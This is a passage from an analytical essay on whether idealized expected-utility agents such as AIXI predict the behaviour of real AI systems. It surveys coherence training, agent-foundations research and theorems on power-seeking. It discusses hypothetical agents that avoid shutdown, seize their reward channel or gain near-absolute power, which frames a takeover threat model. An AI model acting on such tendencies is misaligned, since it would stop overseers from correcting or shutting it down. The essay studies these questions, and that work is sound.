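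Training method might be a better criterion, since developers at least know which method they used. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* contrasts training a model to predict text with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Prediction gives the model a target for every word. The commenter thinks the utility function of such a model, if it has one, is very broad and concerns only the model's next output. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a much narrower set of outcomes, so it may produce something more like the maximizer in the theory.

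A defender could therefore limit the expected-utility model to AIs that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, and experimenters could already check this by testing the same AI before and after that training. In the ladder tests, the version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training did far worse than the finished assistant. This is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because assistant training includes other things, and the unfinished version may just be bad at answering questions.

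The length of a task is also easy to measure. An AI that works for days has more opportunities to undo what it did earlier, so inconsistency should hurt its performance more, and training on long tasks might remove more of that inconsistency. However, in Hägele and colleagues' tests, models' errors became more random over longer attempts, which weakens the case for applying the expected-utility model to long tasks.

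Capability seems the most natural criterion, and we can measure it with tests that don't involve preferences. Carlsmith's conditions can be tested this way. An evaluator can check whether an AI is better than the best humans at persuasion, or whether it understands what it could do with more power, without knowing whether it will seek power. Setting the threshold is harder. "More capable than anything we have tested" will always exclude the AI systems we tested most recently. A defender could instead choose AI that outperforms the best human scientists, for example, but would have to keep that threshold once such an AI existed.

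### Will anything be in the domain?

Even a well-defined domain is of little practical use if no AI systems ever fall within it. Yudkowsky argues in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that powerful AIs are likely to. The practical ways to produce a powerful AI tend to involve strong and general optimization, and an AI that became powerful without it would probably go on to optimize itself. A powerful AI would have to avoid both kinds of optimization to stay outside the domain, and he thinks it would be especially difficult to stop an AI from optimizing itself. He put the probability that powerful AIs will be highly optimized at 75%.

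DragonGod argues, with low confidence, that strong coherence "seems unlikely to emerge from deep learning", the training method that present AI relies on. DragonGod uses "strong coherence" to mean choosing whatever maximizes a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world. An AI could fall short of this by lacking coherent preferences, optimization or fixed goals.

The main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but it didn't produce animals that care only about leaving descendants. Play and friendship helped mammals to survive and reproduce, and mammals now seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod expects training to work similarly and give an AI the varied, situation-dependent values that Pope describes. DragonGod also doesn't expect such an AI to turn itself into a maximizer, and asks one of the commenters whether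 they would take a pill that turned them into one.

Another commenter suggests that an agent with many values will tend to resolve conflicts among the ones it cares about most. But it wouldn't need to become a maximizer in everything it does, and it might not want to, because that would mean changing itself in ways its present values oppose. Such an agent might look coherent only in its most important decisions, so we would have to restrict the expected-utility model to certain kinds of decision as well as certain kinds of AI.

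DragonGod's argument has a more obvious gap. A commenter points out that an agent that doesn't want to become a maximizer can still build one, and that people are already working on AIs with new designs. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated AI directly. Developers can only find one by training, which DragonGod thinks doesn't produce maximizers. The commenter answers that people might learn how within five years, or that AIs might do it much sooner. The commenter adds that it is always possible to put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, although this is a somewhat inefficient algorithm and a very bad idea for most goals.

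This reply makes it fairly plausible that somebody will eventually build something close to a maximizer. Whether that is enough depends on the prediction. If the prediction is that a maximizer with the wrong goal would cause a catastrophe, a single such system could be enough to cause one. But if we want to predict how the AI systems that companies buy next year will behave, most of those systems have to be in the model's domain.

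### Training an AI to satisfy the axioms

Developers could also try to train AI systems to fit the expected-utility model. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving AI models invented choice problems and penalizing them for inconsistent answers. He relies on theorems showing that a set of choices fits some objective if and only if it satisfies certain axioms. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is one such result, but it covers preferences among all possible lotteries, while the theorems Andrews uses apply to a finite list of answers. His method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers or choose the AI's objective.

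One of his penalties is for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. Someone can charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 either way. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, which here is 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 0.05. If the probabilities are consistent, no such profit is possible and the penalty is zero.

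Another penalty is for inconsistent purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a model with $12 to spend buys 2 apples and 5 pears. The prices are then swapped, and it buys 5 apples and 2 pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $9. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both choices, because each time the model could have bought the other basket and $3 of extra fruit. The penalty is 0.25, since the contradiction disappears if we overlook savings of up to 25%. Andrews also describes a test with investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain all of a model's choices.

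Andrews doesn't report training a model this way, but he reviews evidence that training can make models more consistent. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models to make accurate forecasts, and the forecasts became more consistent with each other even though the training didn't reward consistency. We would expect this kind of side effect if Yudkowsky's argument is right. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but substantially fewer in models that did more reasoning. However, Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial inconsistencies in forecasts even from models that reasoned at length.

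If the penalties worked, the domain would simply be the systems that developers had trained until the penalties were close to zero. But this domain might be smaller than it sounds, because Andrews suggests giving the system a role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checking its consistency only within that role. A system could then pass with a different utility function for every role. It could also pass without being good at finding the best action in a complicated situation, and without keeping the same goals when developers retrain it. Passing means that its answers so far fit some objective, which Andrews emphasizes could be terrible.

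Developers may not want full coherence. Andrews notes that expected utility theory rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, which could be a sensible form of caution in an AI, and that developers could train for weaker axioms that allow it. They might also want to keep the gap in preferences that Thornley proposes, where an AI has no preference about when it shuts down. Under the purchasing test, every choice counts as evidence of a preference, so if developers extended the test to choices between earlier and later shutdown, they could train the AI to have the preference they hoped to avoid.

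## Which assumptions are stepping stones, and have any been removed?

A domain assumption can stay in a model permanently, but a heuristic assumption should be temporary. Several researchers who study ideal agents describe them as a first step. They may mean that somebody will remove the idealization later, or only that it makes the problem easier. We can judge the first claim by checking whether anyone has gone on to remove the idealization.

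### Starting with unlimited computing power

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose many of its research problems by imagining that computing power was unlimited. Nate Soares defended this in *MIRI's Approach*, suggesting that researchers ask what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example was how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

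Nobody knew how to write a program that would maximize diamonds. A brute-force program can try a huge number of hypotheses about the world, keep those that fit its observations, and take the actions they predict will score well. But each hypothesis is itself an opaque program, so the brute-force program can read off the predicted score but can't look inside and count the diamonds, even on a bigger computer.

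Soares's main precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No real computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue needed several new ideas to beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who, like Poe, had never thought of searching a tree of moves was not ready to write a practical chess program.

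If we can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we can't solve it with less, since a program with unlimited power could leave some of it unused. But we can't infer how a practical program will behave from a solution that needs unlimited power. For example, Shannon's ideal chess player would never make a mistake, but Deep Blue lost one of the six games in the match it won.

A commenter on Soares's post suggested that extra computing power might make a problem harder, and Soares replied that nobody has to use the extra power. Another commenter agreed, but worried that assuming unlimited computing power could direct attention to the wrong problems. For example, an ideal agent can describe everything in terms of the smallest particles, so researchers ask what happens to its goal of making diamond when it discovers that carbon atoms are made of something smaller. A limited agent would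 never have one complete description of the world. It would switch between rough and detailed descriptions, and its designers would have to make sure that "diamond" kept its meaning in all of them.

### Cannonballs and rockets

Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI and set in a world where people have aeroplanes but not Newton's physics. Beth wants to find out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso objects that nobody will ever travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that people already have good mathematics for cannonballs, while they can't prove anything about a realistic rocket. If they understood the cannonball, they might be able to move on to more realistic cases.

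This worked in our world. Near the ground, the ideal cannonball needs a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second. A real rocket needs enough fuel to gain about 9.4, because gravity and air resistance slow it on the way up. The ideal figure is about a sixth too low, and engineers can calculate the difference. Readers of the dialogue know this, which makes Beth's position look stronger than it would have looked to anyone in her world. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, since people had to solve many other problems.

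### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. Consider every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that don't fit what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
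4. Take the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If the shorter one predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts a reward of −3, pressing it has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. AIXI therefore presses the button if the alternative yields 0.

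AIXI maximizes expected utility, with reward as its utility. No computer can run it, however fast, because it must consider infinitely many programs and no general method can determine whether a program will ever produce its next output. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he contrasts the usual bottom-up work on algorithms with a top-down approach that starts from the ideal, and hopes the two will meet in the middle.

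*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the methods of AI alignment theory, offers another defence. Because Hutter defined AIXI exactly, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else. The article also warns that researchers may simplify away the thing that confuses them. For instance, if they want to know how an agent could trust a successor as capable as itself, it doesn't help to assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly, because the agent would then have to be larger than the successor.

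These authors' reasons amount to different claims:

| Source | Stated reason | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, on choosing problems | "we can do productive mathematical research on them today" | Tractability |
| MIRI, on a future method for modelling the world | "much more amenable to being 'scaled down'" than existing brute-force methods | A hope that later steps will follow |
| MIRI's rocket dialogue | "a lot easier to analyze than a Moon launch"; "incrementally more realistic rocket trajectories" | Both tractability and a promise |
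| Hutter | "start from a general principle and derive effective approximations" | A promise |
| *Unbounded analysis* | more cognitive power "may sometimes move its behavior closer to ideals" | Neither |

The last reason is a negligibility claim about advanced AI, and it needs the same sort of evidence as the claim that lapses from coherence are small. Soares says that the point of solving a problem in principle is to develop concepts, not to run the resulting program. This is weaker than a promise to relax the assumption. On this view, Shannon's work could have been worthwhile even if nobody had ever built a good chess computer.

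### Doing without infinite computation

Hutter himself relaxed the assumption of infinite computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he describes AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length *l* that take no more than time *t*. He proved that it is, in a precise sense, more intelligent than any other agent within those limits. But the number of programs to consider doubles with every extra bit, so there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters.

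Other researchers made approximations that run on real computers. Hutter reports that one approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The approximations lose the guarantee that the agent does as well as possible in every environment.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though we might never know when it had. The paper shows that an agent can meet this standard if it is allowed to be very slightly worse than the best. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes such algorithms as impractical and uses AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence, a benchmark role that doesn't require AIXI to become more realistic.

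In his 2026 survey for mathematicians, Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computation a "serious drawback" of treating agents as utility maximizers. Updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. He mentions economists' theories of bounded rationality as one response and describes several replacements that are more specific.

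One heuristic assumption that has been removed is that a program can search through proofs of any length. It was used to study two programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A program called FairBot reads the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two FairBots cooperate if there is no limit on the length of the proofs they can search. Andrew Critch replaced FairBot with a version that stops searching at a fixed length, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high the limit has to be is an open problem.

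Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. As Levine explains, a logical inductor prices mathematical statements as if they were shares, and revises the prices daily as more theorems are proved. The AI in the earlier example gave a theorem a 30% chance of being true, but gave a 40% chance to the theorem and a lemma both being true. If a share pays $1 when its statement is true, a trader could use the AI's prices to sell a share in the pair for 40 cents, buy one in the theorem for 30 cents, and gain at least 10 cents whichever statements are true.

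A logical inductor may make mistakes like this. It only has to ensure that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. Its beliefs may be inconsistent on any particular day, and there is no deadline for correcting a given mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm could in principle run on an ordinary computer, but it is far too slow to be practical. It also deals only with what an agent should believe, not how the agent should act.

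Levine also describes a view from neuroscience in which an agent is an "active predictor". It approximates exact belief updating by picking the closest match from a simpler set of beliefs that it can handle. Its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe, and it acts to avoid observations that would be surprising under that distribution. Suppose an animal's goal gives a 90% probability to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 0.1 for warmth and 2.3 for cold. The animal will seek shelter if that makes warmth more likely.

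So far this is the same as maximizing expected utility, with utilities of −0.1 and −2.3. The active predictor differs because it values information for its own sake, as an easier substitute for planning how to use it. But in Levine's formal definition, it still chooses the best-scoring policy of all possible policies. This view therefore relaxes the assumption of perfect updating more than the assumption of perfect choice.

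### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running their brain. A real AI runs on hardware that it could damage. Work on embedded agency tries to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Rob Bensinger's description of this work as "trying to remove traditional simplifying assumptions", which is what a heuristic assumption requires.

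The most obvious change is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter tested this in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the altered agent never learns this rule, although the original AIXI does. The agent might never choose such a sequence, and an adjustment to its probabilities solves the problem in environments without chance. It is not known whether the adjustment also works in environments with chance.

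A more successful version gives AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. The agent can then reason about a world that contains agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, which is limit-computable, but they point out that it still has unbounded computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving its own abilities. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme and modelled an agent as only some of the bits in the computation that makes up its world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) likewise treats the environment as a computation that also runs the agent.

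Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show that putting the agent inside the world can change what it does. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, it defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The embedded agents in the paper instead treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, for a payoff of 3 rather than the 1 it would get if both defected.

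Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. The ideal agents also rely on reflective oracles, so nobody can run them exactly. Still, Meulemans and colleagues think they resemble current AI agents built on language models, which also predict both their own actions and their observations.

### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, replaced perfect optimization in a model of existing AI systems. They had three language models play short games with a scripted partner, in which each player repeatedly decided how many tokens to contribute to a common fund, for example, or how much to take from a shared resource. Their Preference-Behavior Model explains each choice as follows:

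1. A utility function scores outcomes by the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Each has its own weight.
2. The player works out the expected utility of each action over the remaining rounds, giving less weight to later gains. In a fraction *ω* of its decisions, it looks only one step ahead.
3. It usually picks a better action, according to the *exp(βu)* rule used earlier for imperfect optimizers, with an extra tendency *b* to repeat its last action.
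4. With probability *ε* it lapses, and picks any of the *n* available actions at random.

The probability of an action *a* is then

*P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n*

where *p_full* and *p_one* are the probabilities from step 3 when the player plans ahead fully and when it looks one step ahead. Abels and colleagues estimated the weights and the other parameters together, favouring values that made the observed choices likely.

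In a simplified example, a player in the last round of a game can keep 10 tokens or contribute them all. If it keeps them, it and its partner get 10 each. If it contributes them, it gets 6 and the partner gets 18. Abels and colleagues divide payoffs by 10, so a completely selfish player values keeping the tokens at 1.0 and contributing them at 0.6. With *β* = 10 and no other imperfections, it contributes 1.8% of the time. If it contributed in the previous round and has a repetition bias of 3, this rises to 27%. Adding a 10% lapse rate raises it to 29%.

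A player with no habits and no lapses would also contribute 29% of the time if it put 26% of the weight on its partner's earnings. This single choice therefore can't distinguish a selfish, habitual player from a mildly generous optimizer. A one-round game could, because with no previous action to repeat, the selfish player would contribute only about 7% of the time, while the generous one would still contribute 29% of the time. Abels and colleagues used 500 varied scenarios for each game, partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique division between preferences and mistakes. An economist who assumes perfect optimization gets a definite utility function more easily, but may be counting mistakes as preferences.

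The added realism improved predictions. Abels and colleagues told the language models what to value, then tried to predict choices they had not used to fit their own model. Their full model predicted these choices better than one that assumed a language model perfectly pursued its instructions. On most measures, it also did better than a model that estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect optimization. So the limits on optimization were not negligible for predicting these choices.

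But Abels and colleagues kept the utility function, and its estimated weights changed from game to game. When they told the language models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. Without such instructions, the models' answers to separate questions about preferences suggested that they gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave the partner's earnings almost none. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because it persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan. Even so, parameters fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the models pursued their instructed goals perfectly.

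The Preference-Behavior Model departs from the ideal agent, but only slightly. The games lasted at most five rounds, and the language models knew the rule their partner would follow. The model also draws more on behavioural economics than on AIXI, so its success is only weak evidence that starting with unlimited computation was a good strategy.

### Are ideal agents like frictionless surfaces?

Agent foundations is the study of what agents are and how they should reason. Its defenders sometimes compare its ideal agents to the frictionless surfaces in introductory mechanics. On a 30-degree slope without friction, a block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, it accelerates at 4.1, and with a coefficient of 0.6, a block at rest doesn't move at all. A student who has learned the frictionless case only needs to add a term for friction to work out the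 other two cases and find the point at which the frictionless prediction fails completely.

Nobody has a term like this that turns an ideal agent into a language model. One contributor to agent foundations thinks non-Euclidean geometry is a better comparison. On this view, the field studies a strange alternate world, not an abstraction of ours, in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The contributor still finds that world interesting and thinks it helps us understand real decisions. But if this view is right, we can't expect to reach our own world by adding corrections one at a time. Another participant replies that much of the field makes no such assumptions, and that getting rid of them is a major goal.

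In the comments on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a critic compares the field to string theory, saying that both study things nobody can test. A defender answers that the field aims to understand agency in general and to make testable predictions about present and near-future systems. The critic asks to see such predictions and doubts that the field's ideal models are relevant, citing the "persistent failure" to connect them with real systems. A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* objects that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. That explains why evidence is scarce, but it doesn't make any particular theory of superintelligence more likely to be true.

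Some critics doubt that the later steps are possible. According to Rice and Manheim, Paul Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, so there may be no precise theory to find. Daniel Dewey grants that there might be one, but thinks it could be too demanding to use, and notes that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Soares answered a similar doubt by saying that people once thought reasoning under uncertainty required many special rules, until Judea Pearl and others found a general method. A commenter replied that the special rules survived in most practical fields for decades, and that neural networks, not Pearl's method, eventually displaced them.

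Rice and Manheim also distinguish between using a theory of agency to build at least one AI that its designers understand and using it to predict how any AI will behave, including one that developers trained without understanding it. They found no MIRI researchers who had defended the work as a way to make such predictions. Designers can try to build an AI that satisfies the theory's assumptions, but forecasters have to predict the behavior of systems that may not satisfy them. So even if the ideal agent is a good first step towards building a safe AI, it may not be a good first step towards predicting what other developers' systems will do.

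### Drawing conclusions before the later steps

By Musgrave's standard, a heuristic assumption is justified if it leads to more accurate descriptions. Researchers have made some progress with logical induction, embedded agents and the Preference-Behavior Model, but each addresses a separate assumption. None of them describes an agent that simultaneously has limited computing power, is part of its world and has goals that change during training.

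Until there is such a description, we can still draw some conclusions from the ideal agent that don't depend on real AI systems resembling AIXI. If nobody can say how to give even an unlimited computer the goal of making diamond, something is missing from our understanding. If AIXI would seize its reward channel, then great intelligence doesn't by itself prevent an agent from doing so.

A prediction that a particular AI will seize its reward channel depends on that AI resembling the ideal agent. Calling the ideal agent a first step towards a more realistic model can't support the prediction, because the added realism might reverse it, as it did for the AI playing against its own copy. To make the prediction now, a forecaster needs evidence that the missing factors don't matter for this behaviour (a negligibility claim) or that the AI is close enough to the ideal (a domain claim).

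## Do predictions of power-seeking survive when the assumptions are relaxed?

A forecaster can test whether a missing factor matters by adding it to the model, keeping the other assumptions, and checking whether the prediction still follows. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis. If an agent that often settles for second best seeks power as much as a perfect maximizer does, the limits on its optimization are negligible for that prediction.

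But all the versions of the model that people try may share another false assumption. An economist might find that a tax lowers employment whether firms are large or small and whether wages are fixed or flexible. If every version assumes a closed economy, their agreement is no evidence that the tax lowers employment in a country that trades.

### Two branches

In the earlier example of power-seeking, an agent could go left, to a single outcome, or right, where it could choose among three others. Suppose the utilities of the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows them.

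As before, a maximizer goes right 75% of the time, because the best outcome is equally likely to be any of the four.

We can relax the optimization assumption by replacing the maximizer with a satisficer that accepts any branch offering at least 0.5. If both branches are acceptable, or neither is, it picks one at random. The left branch is acceptable half the time. The right branch is unacceptable only if all three of its outcomes are below 0.5, which happens with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so it is acceptable 7/8 of the time.

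| Acceptable branches | Probability | Chance of going right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ½ × 7/8 = 14/32 | ½ | 7/32 |
| Right only | ½ × 7/8 = 14/32 | 1 | 14/32 |
| Left only | ½ × 1/8 = 2/32 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | ½ × 1/8 = 2/32 | ½ | 1/32 |

The products add up to 22/32, so the satisficer goes right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that tosses a coin between the branches.

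The satisficer's preference for the right branch is weaker than the maximizer's, and 69% is close to the highest rate at which it can go right. If the satisficer demands at least 0.9, it goes right 59% of the time, because it usually finds neither branch acceptable. If it demands only 0.1, it goes right 55% of the time, because it usually accepts both.

All these agents have utilities that favour no outcome over another. Suppose instead that the left outcome is shutting down on request, and that training has given it a utility between 0.8 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. The other three utilities are as before. If shutting down is worth *x*, the chance that all three other outcomes are worth less is *x*³, which averages 0.74 over this range. The maximizer therefore goes right only 26% of the time, compared with 44% for the satisficer that demands 0.5 and 50% for the coin-tosser.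 It was the most likely of the three to avoid shutdown and is now the least likely, so in this example what the agent wants matters more than how well it optimizes.

### What the theorems assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and gets a reward that depends on the state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that yields at least as much reward as any other. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. The left branch therefore has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number, and the right branch has 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

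Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking any assignment of rewards to states and counting the ways to rearrange it. If the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, and in 18 of them the 3 is on the right. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second. Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on gives it access to many others. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under most arrangements for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward.

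Turner and colleagues point out that real agents rarely see everything or act optimally, and that developers try to choose good rewards, which makes some arrangements of rewards more likely than others. The step that leads to more power also doesn't always suit most goals. In one of their examples, one step leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of about 0.67, yet the second step is optimal for two-thirds of goals.

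*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the agent's way of deciding is "retargetable", meaning that whenever a setting, such as a utility function, leads the agent to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging that setting would lead it to the larger set. If every such setting has *n* rearrangements that do this, and no two settings share one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

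Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer chooses death in two of the six orders, and so does an agent that minimizes utility. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 dies half the time in four of the orders and never in the other two. Averaged over the six orders, each of these agents dies a third of the time, as does one that picks an outcome at random. The result also holds for the *exp(βu)* rule used earlier for imperfect optimizers, and for quantilizers that start from a uniform base distribution.

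These agents choose an outcome and then go to it, whereas the satisficer and the coin-tosser in the branch example chose a branch. If those two had chosen among the four outcomes, they would have gone right 75% of the time, like the maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Their theorem shows that an agent doesn't have to choose well to seek power, but it still has to know which outcomes it can reach and how to reach them.

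The agent also has to care about outcomes. *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, offers a player five possible first moves. Suppose four of them are fatal and climbing down a ladder is safe. An agent with goals about where it ends up will usually climb down. But if an agent is rewarded for the moves themselves, the move with the highest reward will be fatal in four-fifths of the possible arrangements of rewards, so the theorem predicts that most such agents will die.

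Lack of skill can also prevent power-seeking. DQN, an early learning algorithm, wasn't good enough at exploring to get out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards could train it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to retarget, and so will produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. Limited skill would then protect people only until training methods improve.

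Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, while acknowledging that this is a substantive assumption. The agent can rank final outcomes in any way and need not collect rewards along the way. Tarsney assumes only that our uncertainty about its utilities favours no outcome over another, rules nothing out, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

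If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a running agent could do nothing and get roughly what it would get if it were off. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful option, and will accept some risk to get it. Money or computing power might widen the range this way.

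Real options are rarely so easy to compare, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one such an agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and get one of the other three at random. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

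- An agent that is easy to please, for which three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, gets 1 from A and 5/6 from B.
- An agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B.

Without knowing which kind of agent we are dealing with, we can't predict its choice.

The prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would find such power attractive unless gaining it required a large sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. But if AI agents share the world with many others and none has a realistic chance of gaining nearly that much power, Tarsney thinks the theory may be of little use for predicting their behaviour. The prediction is therefore best read as a domain claim about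 agents that could realistically take control.

### What it costs to seek power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, in the branch example, if going right lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, a maximizer with the original random utilities goes right only 45% of the time.

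Gallow also assumes that the agent's desires are random. In a one-off choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be preferred. When there are more acts, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average of several utilities and so is less likely to be extremely high or low. In one example with three acts, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves the least to chance and a 29% chance of choosing the one that leaves the most.

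Gallow also finds biases towards preserving the agent's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He notes that keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down.

One could reply that comparing acts two at a time doesn't show which kind of act is likely to be best. In the branch example, each of any two outcomes is equally likely to be preferred to the other, yet the best of the four is on the right 75% of the time. Similarly, most of the best plans could begin by acquiring resources even if no plan is favoured over any other. Responding to comments on a draft, Gallow acknowledges that an act that opens up more choices begins more plans. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he has no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against chance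 would be stronger.

A small change to the branch example shows why this question is hard to answer in general. If the agent could not control which of the three outcomes it got by going right, that option would be worth the average of their utilities, and the agent would be as likely to go left as right. Access to more outcomes attracts a maximizer only to the extent that it can choose among them.

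### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. An AI might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, or it might pursue some power but not enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

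He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. The first is that it mainly supports the claim that an AI would resist shutdown. That claim is usually used to explain why an AI already trying to disempower humans would be hard to stop, and it doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they give little argument for this.

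Thorstad's second objection is that if the number of options mattered so much, designers could solve the problem by adding harmless ones. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose we replace the left outcome in the branch example with ten ways of counting sheep. If all 13 outcomes have independent random utilities, a maximizer will go left 10/13, or 77%, of the time. A sensible agent would presumably see that the ten are much the same and value them alike, in which case it would go left only 25% of the time. But then counting shutdown as one state and everything else as many isn't enough to predict that the agent will avoid shutdown.

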